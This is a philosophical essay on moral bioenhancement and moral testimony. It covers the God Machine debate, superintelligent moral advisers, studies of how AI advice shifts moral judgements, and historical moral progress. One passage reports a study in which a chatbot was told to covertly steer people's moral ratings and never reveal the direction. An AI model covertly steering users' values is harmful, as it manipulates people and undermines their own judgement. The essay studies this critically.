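*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) describes a slightly different machine. It acts just before or immediately after someone decides on an act such as murder, torture or rape, and it may make the person forget the idea. It leaves people free to commit petty theft and evade taxes, although both can lead to prison in many countries. The change in timing also affects whether people can choose evil. If the machine waits for a firm intention, they can still choose evil but can't carry it out, as a footnote to the 2012 paper points out. If it acts just before the decision, they can't choose evil either.

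Suppose the statistician on the drug trial would go to prison for leaving the two deaths out of her report. Under the 2012 machine, she would decide to hide them, then find that she couldn't bring herself to do it. Under the 2016 machine, she might never get as far as deciding. A guardian could instead leave her mind alone and stop the file from being sent, and she would then know that she had tried to lie. The God Machine is therefore more intrusive than a guardian needs to be, though it is much easier to hide.

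Savulescu and Persson point out that people aren't free to murder now, because the law forbids and punishes it. They think it is better to change a would-be murderer's mind than to lock him up for life after he has killed someone. If we knew that a child was about to kill, we would hold the child back by force, and they don't see why a gentler method would be worse.

Savulescu and Persson would prefer people to volunteer for the machine, as Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. His order expressed his autonomy, even though he later begged the men to untie him. But criminals would seldom volunteer, so Savulescu and Persson accept that the authorities would have to connect some people against their will. The comparison also makes the machine seem less intrusive than it is, because the ropes held only Ulysses' body. He still wanted to reach the Sirens and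 knew why he couldn't.

### Harris on praise, liberty and trust

The argument predates the God Machine. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu warned that modern weapons could let one wicked person kill millions, and concluded that safe moral enhancement, if developed, should be compulsory. Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) with a line from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris takes "sufficient to have stood" to mean knowing what is good, and he calls that sufficiency worthless, "literally morally bankrupt, without freedom to fall".

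Persson and Savulescu answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that traditional moral education would probably not be enough to stop people from using such weapons. Harris attacked their God Machine in *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014) and in his book *How to Be Good* (2016). His objections concern praise, liberty and trust in the machine.

"There is no virtue in doing what you must," Harris writes. If so, nobody under the God Machine deserves credit for refraining from murder. Persson and Savulescu give Frankfurt's reply, that people still deserve credit if the mechanism never acts on them. This reply doesn't apply to a man if the machine erased his intention to kill. He will probably take credit anyway, since he believes his conscience stopped him, and he may even be prouder of himself than people who never wanted to kill anyone.

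The loss of liberty doesn't depend on who deserves praise. Harris compares a person with such a mechanism in their brain to someone in a room who doesn't know that it is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree that you aren't free to leave such a room, but they say that if you choose to stay, you stay freely, because you deliberate just as you would if the door were open. Suppose you wonder whether the door is locked but don't check, because you want to stay anyway. You freely choose not to check, and they think it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on what you would have found.

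Harris answers that John Locke, who also discussed a man in a locked room, agreed that the man stays voluntarily but denied that he is at liberty to leave. Harris then imagines that the machine takes a dislike to Italian and deletes his knowledge of it while he sleeps. He says he would have lost something even if he never tried to speak Italian again.

Given Locke's distinction, both sides can be right about the room. Harris accuses Persson and Savulescu of thinking that people lose a capacity only when they try to use it and fail, but they say plainly that the machine removes the ability to do serious wrong. Harris's example shows that a loss can be real even if nobody notices it, but not that every such loss is serious. Speaking Italian allows someone to read Dante and talk to people in Rome, but it is much harder to say what the ability to torture is good for.

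Harris also compares life under the machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu think this is a wild exaggeration, because the machine restricts people about as much as the laws of a decent state, which nobody calls slavery. They admit that people can break laws and take the punishment, which the machine would not allow.

Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, gives a stronger argument for something like Harris's comparison. He uses Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. For example, a slave is still unfree if his kind master never gives an order. Sparrow argues that the God Machine could make people unfree in this sense even if it would act only when they chose to do wrong. The objection applies to the honest majority as well as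 to would-be murderers. A guardian's benevolence alone wouldn't answer it, since the slave's master is benevolent too.

Harris also questions whether anyone could trust the machine's judgement. He argues that it would have to think for itself, and that it might then reach a monstrous conclusion. It might decide that beautiful sights and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. He asks how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine.

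Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. But some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden and others permanently permitted, and the machine would interfere if members were about to change either. People who control a power aren't at its mercy, so the assembly could have been a good answer to Sparrow, but it doesn't fully control a machine that may change its members' minds. The machine would also be doing more than its inventors first allowed, since voting is not an atrocity.

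Even an independent assembly would have trouble finding the machine's mistakes. Suppose the machine wrongly stopped a group of rebels from shooting a tyrant. The rebels would believe they had changed their own minds, so none would complain. Review would require the machine to keep a record of its interventions and show it to someone. The assembly would also need a way to tell whether the record was complete.

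Sparrow thinks any technology for shaping people's behaviour biologically is much more likely to do harm than good. That may be reason enough not to build one, but it leaves open what people would lose under a reliable guardian.

Harris also argues in his 2010 paper that wickedness may not be the most likely cause of a catastrophe. He borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots", whose incompetence could do as much damage as malice. Persson and Savulescu mention in passing that the machine might also prevent atrocities that nobody intends. But a careless laboratory technician has no evil intention to detect, so the machine would have to predict the effects of innocent acts and change the minds of people who meant no harm. This would make its interference far less limited.

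### What the 2016 exchange cost each side

Persson and Savulescu define moral enhancement as strengthening people's motivation to do what they ought to do, for example by making them feel more sympathy when they have reason to. They say a mechanism that forces a right decision isn't moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation. Harris accused them of contradicting themselves. He said that in 2008 they had wanted enhancement powerful enough to ensure that no one would cause a catastrophe, but now spoke only of motivating people, while still defending a machine that ensured good behaviour.

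Persson and Savulescu (2016) replied in *Enharrisment* that moral enhancement need not undermine freedom. They argued that the God Machine does undermine it and so isn't moral enhancement, but that it might still be justified, because freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being.

Harris treated this position as a retreat, but Savulescu and Persson had already taken it in 2012. It means they can't defend the machine as they defend drugs that increase sympathy, by saying that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. Yet their original worry was that one person with an engineered strain of smallpox might kill most of humanity. Greater sympathy would make such people rarer, but only something like the machine could rule them out. Savulescu and Persson therefore haven't described a method that both preserves freedom and guarantees safety.

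Persson and Savulescu agree with Harris that the machine doesn't make anyone more moral, so he gains little by proving it. A locked cockpit door is useful even though it doesn't improve a hijacker's character. Harris has to show that the freedom to commit atrocities is worth the harm to the victims, and Persson and Savulescu think its value is "vanishingly small" in comparison. They also deny that a right to autonomy could include a right to commit them.

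In 2010, Harris wrote that he would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, though he admitted that he might lack the courage when the time came. This is an admirable attitude to take toward your own life, but a murder victim hasn't agreed to die for anyone's freedom and might well have chosen differently.

### Little Alex and Danaher's catalyst

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller defends the freedom to fall with the example of "Little Alex", the teenage narrator of Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex beats and rapes people for fun until the state conditions him to feel sick at the thought of violence. The prison chaplain objects that Alex can no longer make moral choices, and Hauskeller thinks this is a serious loss, even though Alex has stopped hurting people.

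But the treatment also leaves Alex unable to defend himself when his old victims attack him, and it ruins Beethoven for him. The God Machine would do neither. A fairer test would be an Alex who still loved music, could still fight off an attacker, and believed that he had grown out of violence. Many readers would still feel that something was wrong, but they could explain it only by his lack of freedom.

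John Danaher replies that moral freedom is a catalyst that makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse, but is not good in itself. This fits the common judgment that a man deliberately drowning a child is worse than a flood drowning one. If freedom were good in itself, the murderer's freedom would be a good feature of the murder that the flood lacked, which is hard to believe.

Whether the catalyst view supports prevention depends on how much evil people would otherwise do. Suppose two towns are identical except that one has a God Machine. In each town, people do 1,000 good deeds a year at moments when they could have done something terrible. For example, a nurse might give the correct dose to a rich patient whose will leaves her money. Each good deed is worth 10 units, or 12 if the person has moral freedom. A grave wrong is worth minus 100, or minus 120 if the person is free.

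The town without a machine then scores 12,000 minus 120 for each grave wrong. The town with the machine has no grave wrongs. If the machine takes away everyone's moral freedom in these situations, that town scores 10,000. If it takes away only the freedom of the people it stops, the town scores 12,000.

| Grave wrongs a year if nothing stops them | No machine | Machine, if nobody keeps moral freedom | Machine, if the people it never stops keep theirs |
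|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 11,400 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 17 | 9,960 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

If the machine removes everyone's moral freedom, it does more harm than good in a town of near-saints. On the catalyst view, where freedom makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse, the machine becomes worthwhile once it would prevent seventeen grave wrongs. If freedom improved good deeds without making bad ones worse, the machine would have to prevent more than twenty. The catalyst view therefore makes prevention somewhat easier to justify than a view on which freedom can only add value.

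Seventeen comes from invented figures. If a grave wrong were ten times as bad, two would be enough. Many people would refuse to make this calculation, because the murdered patient gets no benefit from the extra value of other nurses' good deeds. But anyone who accepts the catalyst view has to weigh the wrongs against that extra value somehow, and can't condemn or approve of prevention without knowing what people would do if left alone.

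This creates a difficulty for Savulescu and Persson's story. By 2050 moral enhancement has worked so well that the machine hardly ever acts, which puts their world near the top of the table, where the machine does the least good. They could reply that the one atrocity left to prevent might be the release of the engineered smallpox. They could also say that the last column is the right one, because an idle machine leaves the honest nurse as free, in the sense that matters, as she was before. The machine would then be worth having if it prevented even one grave wrong. Someone who accepted both this second reply and the catalyst view could still object that the machine dominates people or might go wrong, but not that it makes the nurse's honesty worth less.

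### Which freedom the machine removes

Diéguez and Véliz doubt that people need the freedom to fall to be free. They argue that a well-brought-up person, for whom doing evil is a remote option, is no less free than an evildoer. If parents raise a daughter so that it never seriously occurs to her to torture a cat, nobody thinks they have restricted her freedom. Diéguez and Véliz add that moral enhancement might make up for lost options by helping people notice new ones. A father who no longer considers hitting his son may think of several ways to talk to him.

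This is a good defence of moral enhancement but a weaker one of the machine. Evil is a remote option for the daughter because of what she cares about, and she could still do it if she came to care about different things. The machine makes evil impossible for the people who most want to do it.

Some people in Savulescu and Persson's story care a great deal about this difference. These lovers of freedom take extra classes and advanced therapy to rid themselves of all evil intentions, so that the machine will never have to intervene. Savulescu and Persson say these people keep their complete freedom. But the machine still watches them and would stop them if they relapsed. By the standard of Harris's example of the secretly cancelled passport, they are no freer than their neighbours. And if never being stopped is enough for complete freedom, every honest person already has it without taking the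 classes.

Pugh, in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, finds "freedom to fall" ambiguous. It could mean the freedom to choose what you know to be wrong, or the freedom to carry out that choice. Harris wants both, since he says autonomy requires the possibility of falling and "the freedom to choose to fall". Harris's argument about virtue depends mainly on the freedom to choose, because a person who decides to be honest when she could have decided to lie has shown something about herself, whatever happens next. His argument about liberty also depends on the freedom to act, as the cancelled passport shows.

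A guardian that only stopped files from being sent and punches from landing could therefore answer much of the argument about virtue, because the statistician would still have to decide for herself whether to lie. But people would soon notice that their crimes always failed, and a choice between honesty and a lie that can't succeed is not much of a test. Changing people's minds avoids this problem only because they don't realise it has happened. A guardian that wanted to keep its prevention secret would thus have a reason to change people's minds, even though this takes away more freedom than blocking their actions.

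The machine might need neither method if it could talk people out of their crimes. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, a 2021 paper that extends the debate to AI, argues that interventions aimed at people's moral emotions bypass their reasoning and make them passive recipients, even if they have consented. This counts against Savulescu and Persson's appeal to Ulysses. Education and therapy are different because they require people to take part. The paper instead proposes an AI that, like Socrates, uses dialogue to help people make better decisions themselves.

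A superintelligence would complicate this contrast, since it could presumably predict which words would work. If it asked the statistician to picture the next patient to take the drug, she would be thinking about what makes her lie wrong. If it instead mentioned her late father because it had found that any mention of him made her honest, it would be using words much as the God Machine uses light. Either conversation might lead her to the same honest report, but only the first would do so by getting her to consider a good reason.

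Some people intent on murder would hear the best possible reasons against it and go ahead anyway. The guardian would then have to let the victim die, alter the attacker's mind directly, or physically stop him. Physically stopping him is roughly what people already expect of the police. He would still have tried to kill someone, and he would know it.

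## Moral understanding when a wiser mind could give the answer

A guardian could leave people's minds and actions alone and just tell them what is right. People would still be free to do wrong, because they could ignore the advice. But someone who always followed it might behave well for fifty years without becoming much wiser.

A person who grows morally usually gets better at judging what to do, cares more about the people her choices affect, and comes to understand the reasons that make acts right or wrong. She may do one without the others. A father may love his daughter but not know whether to punish her for lying, and a lawyer may see why a contract is unfair but draft it anyway. A superintelligent guardian could tell someone the right thing to do in one sentence, but philosophers disagree about how much else it could give her.

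### Hills on knowledge without understanding

*Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (Hills 2009) gives the best-known argument that we lose something when we rely on moral testimony, which is telling someone that an act is right or wrong. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) quotes Hills's example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to doubt that she should. She asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks she still doesn't understand why, even if the friend adds that modern farming is cruel. Eleanor couldn't say whether eating fish is also wrong, or eating animals that farmers treat well.

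In a later survey, *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) compares moral understanding to know-how, such as knowing how to swim. People develop it through practice and usually can't get it by listening to others. It helps them judge new cases correctly. It also lets them act for the reasons that make an act right, which Hills thinks moral worth requires. She describes a virtuous person as a "moral compass" who responds to moral reasons directly, not through other people's opinions. Such a person will gladly talk a problem through but tends not to accept "pure" moral testimony, a verdict given without reasons.

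With a guardian available, the ability to judge new cases becomes less useful, though not useless, because people can ask about those too. A person still has to notice that a situation raises a moral question before she can ask about it, and noticing takes some understanding. The guardian could speak up unasked, but it would then have to interrupt people very often.

### A consent form

Suppose the coordinator of the twelve researchers' drug trial asks parents to sign the consent form within an hour of hearing that their child has the disease. She does this because children who start treatment early do better. The guardian tells her that this is wrong and gives no reasons. She has good grounds for trusting it, so she starts waiting two days, which is long enough for parents to think but too short to harm the children. The families are better off at once. A month later, a colleague suggests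 collecting blood samples from the laboratory's cleaners, with their supervisor handing out the forms. The coordinator sees no problem, since none of the cleaners has just had terrible news.

Suppose the guardian teaches her instead. It asks what she remembers of a day when she got bad news herself. It introduces her to a mother who signed because she feared the doctor would lose interest in her son if she refused. It explains that consent means little unless people can take in what they are agreeing to and feel able to refuse. Then it gives her some cases to judge. She gets the first few wrong, argues about them, and improves.

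Hills lists six abilities that people have, in the right circumstances, if they understand why an act is wrong. The coordinator's two educations give her very different shares of these abilities.

| Ability | After the bare verdict | After the teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Untested, since nobody has offered one | She follows the guardian's |
| Explain the wrong in her own words | "The guardian said so" | "They couldn't take it in, and they didn't dare refuse" |
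| Reach the verdict from the reasons | She had the facts and missed it | She would now see it for herself |
| Reach the right verdict in a similar case | She approves the cleaners' forms | She sees that they may be afraid to refuse their supervisor |
| Supply the reason, given the verdict | She can only guess | Shock, and fear of displeasing the doctor |
| Supply the reason in a similar case, given the verdict | She guesses that cleaners are too busy | Fear of displeasing the supervisor |

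Much of Hills's objection therefore doesn't apply to teaching. The coordinator now waits because of the parents' fear, not the guardian's authority, and would go on waiting if the guardian fell silent. Hills (2019) later drew a similar distinction in *Moral testimony* between "transmission", which gives people second-hand knowledge, and "propagation", a kind of teaching that gives them first-hand knowledge.

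The guardian could tell the coordinator the verdict today and teach her to understand it over the following month. If it withheld the verdict until she had worked it out, frightened parents would go on signing forms in the meantime. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants Hills that testimony gives at best knowledge, but argues that this doesn't show people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony.

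Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that people can gain moral understanding from what others tell them. For the opposing view, Sliwa quotes Stephen Grimm's comparison with a mathematical proof, in which a student may accept every step on trust and still not see how the theorem follows. Sliwa answers that accepting a sentence isn't the same as learning everything the speaker knows. When a doctor says that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, another doctor can rule out other types of lung cancer, while a layman learns little more than that it was cancer. Sliwa thinks Eleanor could come to understand what is wrong with eating meat through many conversations over several weeks, as she learned how farmers keep and kill animals.

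A single remark can sometimes be enough to give someone moral understanding. Sliwa imagines Samir, who has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend. He sees that honesty might protect his friend and might also end the friendship, but he can't decide which matters more. Someone he trusts tells him that his friend's well-being does. Because he already appreciated both considerations, Sliwa thinks he now understands why he should speak. Hills defines understanding as a set of abilities, while Sliwa defines it as a large enough amount of knowledge. A guardian could foster understanding on either account if it both set exercises to build the abilities and filled in detail to add the knowledge.

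### When refusing advice is reckless

Sliwa's 2012 paper also defends people who simply take advice. In its example, Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a dangerous region. She can't decide whether dodging her family's questions would amount to lying, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts. Hardly anyone would criticise her for this. People may be biased about their own affairs, and some people are better than others at spotting unfairness or bullying, just as an experienced doctor sees more in an X-ray. If Anna kept thinking after she had the answer, she might do worse, because she could talk herself out of it.

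Other cases do look disturbing, as when Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. Sliwa argues that Sam's need to ask is what disturbs us, and that given this need, phoning is the best thing he can do. Someone who seeks reliable advice because she wants to do right deserves credit for it, while someone who refuses it deserves blame, and more blame if she refuses in order to make her own act more praiseworthy. This is a convincing reply to any coordinator who insisted on working out the ethics of consent by herself while parents suffered the consequences of her mistakes.

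Hills accepts part of this. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but "have one glass" is bad advice for people who can't stop there. Likewise, she thinks some people should develop their moral understanding by using it, while others should find someone reliable and do as they are told. Her reason for telling the second group to defer is that they would fail by themselves. Everyone might seem to belong in that group when compared with a superintelligence, but having a wiser adviser available doesn't make anyone's own judgement worse.

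Constant use of a superintelligent adviser might lead a person to stop making her own moral decisions. Sliwa describes Maria, who has so little confidence that she hands all her moral decisions to her husband. Sliwa objects that Maria has given up deciding, and thinks it would be just as bad if she let him choose her clothes. This seems right, but it is easier to take advice without handing over the decision when the adviser is a friend who is sometimes busy and sometimes wrong. Anna, who asks a friend for advice, has to consider whether the friend has understood the problem. With a superintelligent guardian she would have little reason to do this, and after a few years her reliance on it might be hard to distinguish from Maria's reliance on her husband.

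People also need some judgement of their own to know whom to trust. In her 2017 paper, Sliwa considers a woman who judges badly but always consults reliable advisers. Sliwa says the woman can't gain knowledge from them unless she can recognise reliable advisers, which takes at least some ability to recognise kindness, generosity and good sense. Her 2012 paper requires less. It compares someone like Sam to a colour-blind person, who can safely ask almost anyone about colours because almost anyone sees them better. That works where most of the available advisers are reliable, but it would not help people who all relied on one machine and had stopped making moral judgements. The thought experiment stipulates that the guardian is benevolent, but the people living under it would have to find that out and keep checking. This gives them a practical reason to keep their moral understanding even if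 the guardian always has a better answer.

It may be harder to give someone better motives than better judgement. Several philosophers hold that testimony changes what people believe but not what they feel. David Enoch, whom Sliwa quotes in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, finds something "objectionably cold" in a moral judgement that rests only on deference. Sliwa disagrees. She imagines a mother who has left her job to look after two toddlers. The mother is irritable with her husband and feels guilty about it because he works so hard. A friend remarks that the mother works all day too. She begins to notice how much she does, her guilt eases, and she realises that she feels taken for granted.

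If Sliwa is right, the guardian could change the coordinator's feelings as well as her opinions by introducing her to the right mother, but it couldn't care in her place. A skilled adviser could just as easily draw her attention to the wrong things. For example, someone could have persuaded the mother of the toddlers that she was ungrateful by reminding her of her husband's long hours.

### Whether people learn from an AI's moral advice

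Experiments show that people's moral judgements move a long way towards an AI's advice. They show much less about whether people understand the advice.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether giving reasons changes how much moral advice influences people. In May 2023 they asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, that ChatGPT had written some months earlier. Half the conditions attributed the advice to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed "moral advisor".

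| Supposed source | Thought pushing right after advice to push: with argument / without | After advice not to push: with argument / without |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% / 77% | 27% / 23% |
| Moral advisor | 75% / 78% | 18% / 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, and adding an argument did not detectably change it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. People who followed ChatGPT rated its advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6), so reasons may have made them more comfortable with a choice they would have made anyway. This looks like compliance, but the participants read a few sentences in a five-minute study, which is very different from the coordinator's month of lessons.

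In the first experiment of *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on a measure of rule-based thinking and 0.98 lower on utilitarian thinking. Two weeks later the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

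Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be true, but all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may just have remembered their earlier decisions. Each chatbot also won over the people who happened to be assigned to it, so its success was no sign that it was right.

The second experiment, with 274 Americans, comes closer to a test of understanding, because after the dilemmas everyone considered 11 public policies that the chatbots hadn't discussed. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based thinking, and through that shift it reduced their willingness to vote for all 11 policies, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, restrictions on firearms and the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any of them. The rule-based chatbot's influence clearly carried over to new questions, but Lyu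 and colleagues attribute this to a wish to avoid responsibility for a possible wrong by leaving things as they are. If they are right, people became warier of change in general, which doesn't show that they could better tell which changes are wrong.

Two other studies suggest how people might absorb moral views without examining them. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to steer people's ratings and never reveal the direction. A person who doesn't know that she is being steered has no reason to look for the other side's arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), which studied how younger and older people revise moral judgements, mentions a proposal by Landes and colleagues that people check an AI's answer for obvious mistakes and, if they find none, accept it as "good enough". A superintelligence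 would seldom make an obvious mistake, so people who check answers this way would accept nearly everything it told them.

Hills's list suggests a better test. Researchers could teach people why an act is wrong, then give them a new case in which the same reason supports the opposite verdict, and ask them to explain the difference. For the coordinator, the new case might be a child who will die tonight without the drug. A coordinator who had learned only to wait two days would wrongly wait in this case too.

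### What people learn from having done wrong

Suppose instead that the coordinator learned about consent from a mistake. She pressed a father to sign, the drug made his daughter very ill, and he later told the coordinator that he hadn't known he could refuse. She apologised, visited the family for months and rewrote the form. Intuitively, she now knows something that the coordinator who was patiently taught doesn't.

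Part of the difference is that she has seen the harm for herself. Sliwa discusses George Orwell's account of a hanging in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw what it meant to destroy a healthy, conscious man. Sliwa argues that even the most detailed description can't match what people learn by perceiving something. But Orwell learned this from watching, not from remorse over a crime he had planned, and his essay has taught much of it to readers who have never seen an execution. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) defends the related claim that being the victim of a wrong gives a person a distinctive understanding of it. Here the father has that understanding, and the coordinator could get some of it by listening to him, as the taught coordinator did by listening to the mother.

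There is little direct evidence on whether doing wrong teaches people more than instruction does. In *Learning from Moral Failure*, the psychologists Cashman and Cushman note that educators usually try to minimise the chance that anyone will act wrongly. They consider whether letting people fail could sometimes teach them better, and propose research to help settle the question.

Studies of guilt mostly measure what people do next, and *Atoning Past Indulgences* reviews several. Participants who had given someone painful shocks were more likely to help with a later request, and people who recalled a past immoral act cheated less on a later test. Guilt can also lead to pointless suffering. People who recalled excluding someone kept their arms in painfully cold water for longer than people who recalled something neutral. Guilt can distort judgement too. In one experiment from *The Role of Guilt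 and Empathy on Prosocial Behavior*, guilty participants made amends to their victim at a third person's expense rather than their own. When the experimenters made them feel empathy for the third person, they gave that person more and kept less for themselves. So guilt can strongly motivate people to put things right, but they may need something else to see what would be fair.

People can feel guilty even when no one has suffered. *A Theory of Guilt Appeals* describes an experiment by Regan, Williams and Sparling in which some participants came to falsely believe they had damaged the experimenter's camera. A guardian could teach people this way, but it would have to lie to them. It could be more honest with the statistician by openly blocking her false report. She could then feel ashamed of what she had tried to do and apologise to her colleagues, without any patient taking a dangerous drug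 because of her.

If a guardian prevented every wrong, people would get no practice at making amends. Making amends is partly a skill, because people have to learn to apologise without making excuses and to accept that the other person may not forgive them. But a guardian that prevented only grave wrongs would still leave them plenty of broken promises and unkind remarks to practise on.

A person's own wrongdoing may be best at teaching her about herself. The coordinator learned that she will press a frightened man when she is behind on recruitment. Had she read about someone else doing it, she would probably have thought she never would. The guardian could have warned her, but she might not have believed it. A blocked attempt would have been harder to dismiss, though perhaps still easier than seeing the father's face, and he would presumably have preferred that she learn it some other way.

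## Whether moral progress has depended on costly mistakes

The coordinator broke consent rules when she hurried a father into signing a form. Those rules exist partly because researchers in Germany and Alabama once treated people much worse. Many people conclude from such histories that humanity has to learn morality through serious wrongdoing. If they are right, a guardian that had prevented those crimes would also have prevented people from learning from them.

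Suppose a lorry kills a girl at a junction, and the council then installs traffic lights. Someone could say that her death prompted the lights, that it was necessary because the council would not have acted otherwise, or that the lights were worth her death. Now suppose that parents had been writing to the council about the junction for six years. Her death still prompted the lights, but the council could have acted without it, and hardly anyone would tell her family that the lights were worth it.

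Evidence that a wrong prompted progress doesn't show that the wrong was necessary, let alone worthwhile, though people often assume it does. The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind", so the war clearly helped prompt the Declaration. But "it took a world war to produce the Declaration" can mean either that the Declaration followed the war or that it required one. If it didn't require one, it can't justify the harm the war did, since people could have had the Declaration with less harm. Even if it did, the harm may have been far too great to justify.

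### What Britain learned by abolishing slavery

In 2014 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave a lecture on moral progress and Britain's abolition of slavery. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, she began with John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*. As a younger man he had captained slave ships and tortured and killed captives without scruple, although he was deeply religious. He looked back on this in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Newton had seen the suffering more closely than almost anyone in Britain, but seeing it was not enough to teach him that it was wrong.

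Anderson's explanation is that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she shows that even reformers can do this. The French philosopher Condorcet argued that women should have equal rights immediately, because men were violating their rights. He agreed that slavery violated slaves' rights, but he proposed freeing most of them only after decades, so that their owners would not be ruined. Argument alone did little to correct such biases. Anderson (2015) finds that American abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule mostly failed against prejudices that racism and inequality had entrenched.

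Slaveholders also claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the northern states. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. She holds that slaves declared their rejection of the system through every act of resistance, from running away to breaking tools. On her view, moral principles are ones that everyone could agree to live by, so this rejection was direct evidence that slavery was wrong.

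Anderson compares bias in moral reasoning to wishful thinking in medicine, which researchers control with blinded trials. She thinks the powerful also need a check on their bias, and that it has to come from people who disrupt business as usual. Britain's abolitionists were very good at this. Anderson (2014) says in *Interview by Simon Cushing* that they "essentially invented the social movement" by combining local chapters, petitions, slogans, documentary evidence and reports on how legislators had voted.

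The change was quick once it began. In 1783 a London court heard the case of the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard so that the owners could claim insurance. Philip Morgan (2010) recounts that the Lord Chief Justice compared this to throwing horses overboard, and that the House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the slave trade that same year. In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and others founded a committee to campaign for abolition (Anti-Slavery International, *Anti-Slavery Movement*). Within ten years of dismissing the petition, the Commons had voted overwhelmingly for abolition, although the trade remained legal until 1807.

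A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how people can know that they learned something about slavery without assuming that their present beliefs are right. She answers by looking at how the beliefs changed. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, names two processes that give reason to trust the result: reducing bias, and "experiments in living", in which people try out new rules and see whether they can live with them.

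Parliament began one such experiment on 1 August 1834, when it abolished slavery in most of the empire's colonies. The more than 800,000 people enslaved there did not become free that day. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, explains that in Jamaica they first had to serve an apprenticeship of four to six years, depending on their occupation. They owed their former masters about 45 hours of unpaid work a week, under the supervision of magistrates. The planters received £6 million in compensation. The apprenticeship was meant to turn slaves into wage labourers, and *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* adds that most British supporters of emancipation thought freed people would have to learn the value of wages. The Act also banned most of the tactics apprentices could have used to bargain, such as working slowly.

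The apprentices had different ideas about freedom, and the system ended in 1838, two years early. Many in Jamaica then left the estates to farm for themselves. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that by contesting the terms of their work, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. The freed people also partly corrected racist beliefs about what they would do once free.

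So people did learn from a trial of freedom. Another fifty years of slavery would have taught Parliament nothing about how free Jamaicans would live. Parliament also did not need the apprenticeship to find out that slaves wanted immediate freedom. Anti-Slavery International's *Abolition and Emancipation* describes both an armed revolt led by an enslaved man called Bussa in Barbados in 1816 and Elizabeth Heyrick's 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*.

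### Codes written after atrocities

In December 1946 an American military court in Nuremberg put 23 people on trial, most of them doctors, mainly for murderous experiments on prisoners. The defence argued that no international code governed such research, and that American scientists had infected prisoners with malaria. The judges responded in their August 1947 judgment with ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential".

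This was already known in Germany, where the interior ministry had issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent for experiments on people. Early in 1943, Polish women at the Ravensbrück camp gave the commandant a written protest against the operations that doctors were performing on their legs. The doctors knew that the women objected and had the power to ignore them.

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. The Nazis had shown what a government could do to its own citizens while other states treated it as an internal matter, and the drafters wanted to end that excuse. But lawyers at the Institute of International Law had already proposed a declaration of individual rights in 1929. In May 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jew who had lost his job in Upper Silesia, petitioned the League of Nations against Germany's new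 anti-Jewish laws. A treaty protected minorities in that region, so Germany had to suspend the laws there until the treaty expired in 1937. The League had no such power in the rest of Germany. The war gave governments a motive to act in 1948 on a complaint they had heard in 1933.

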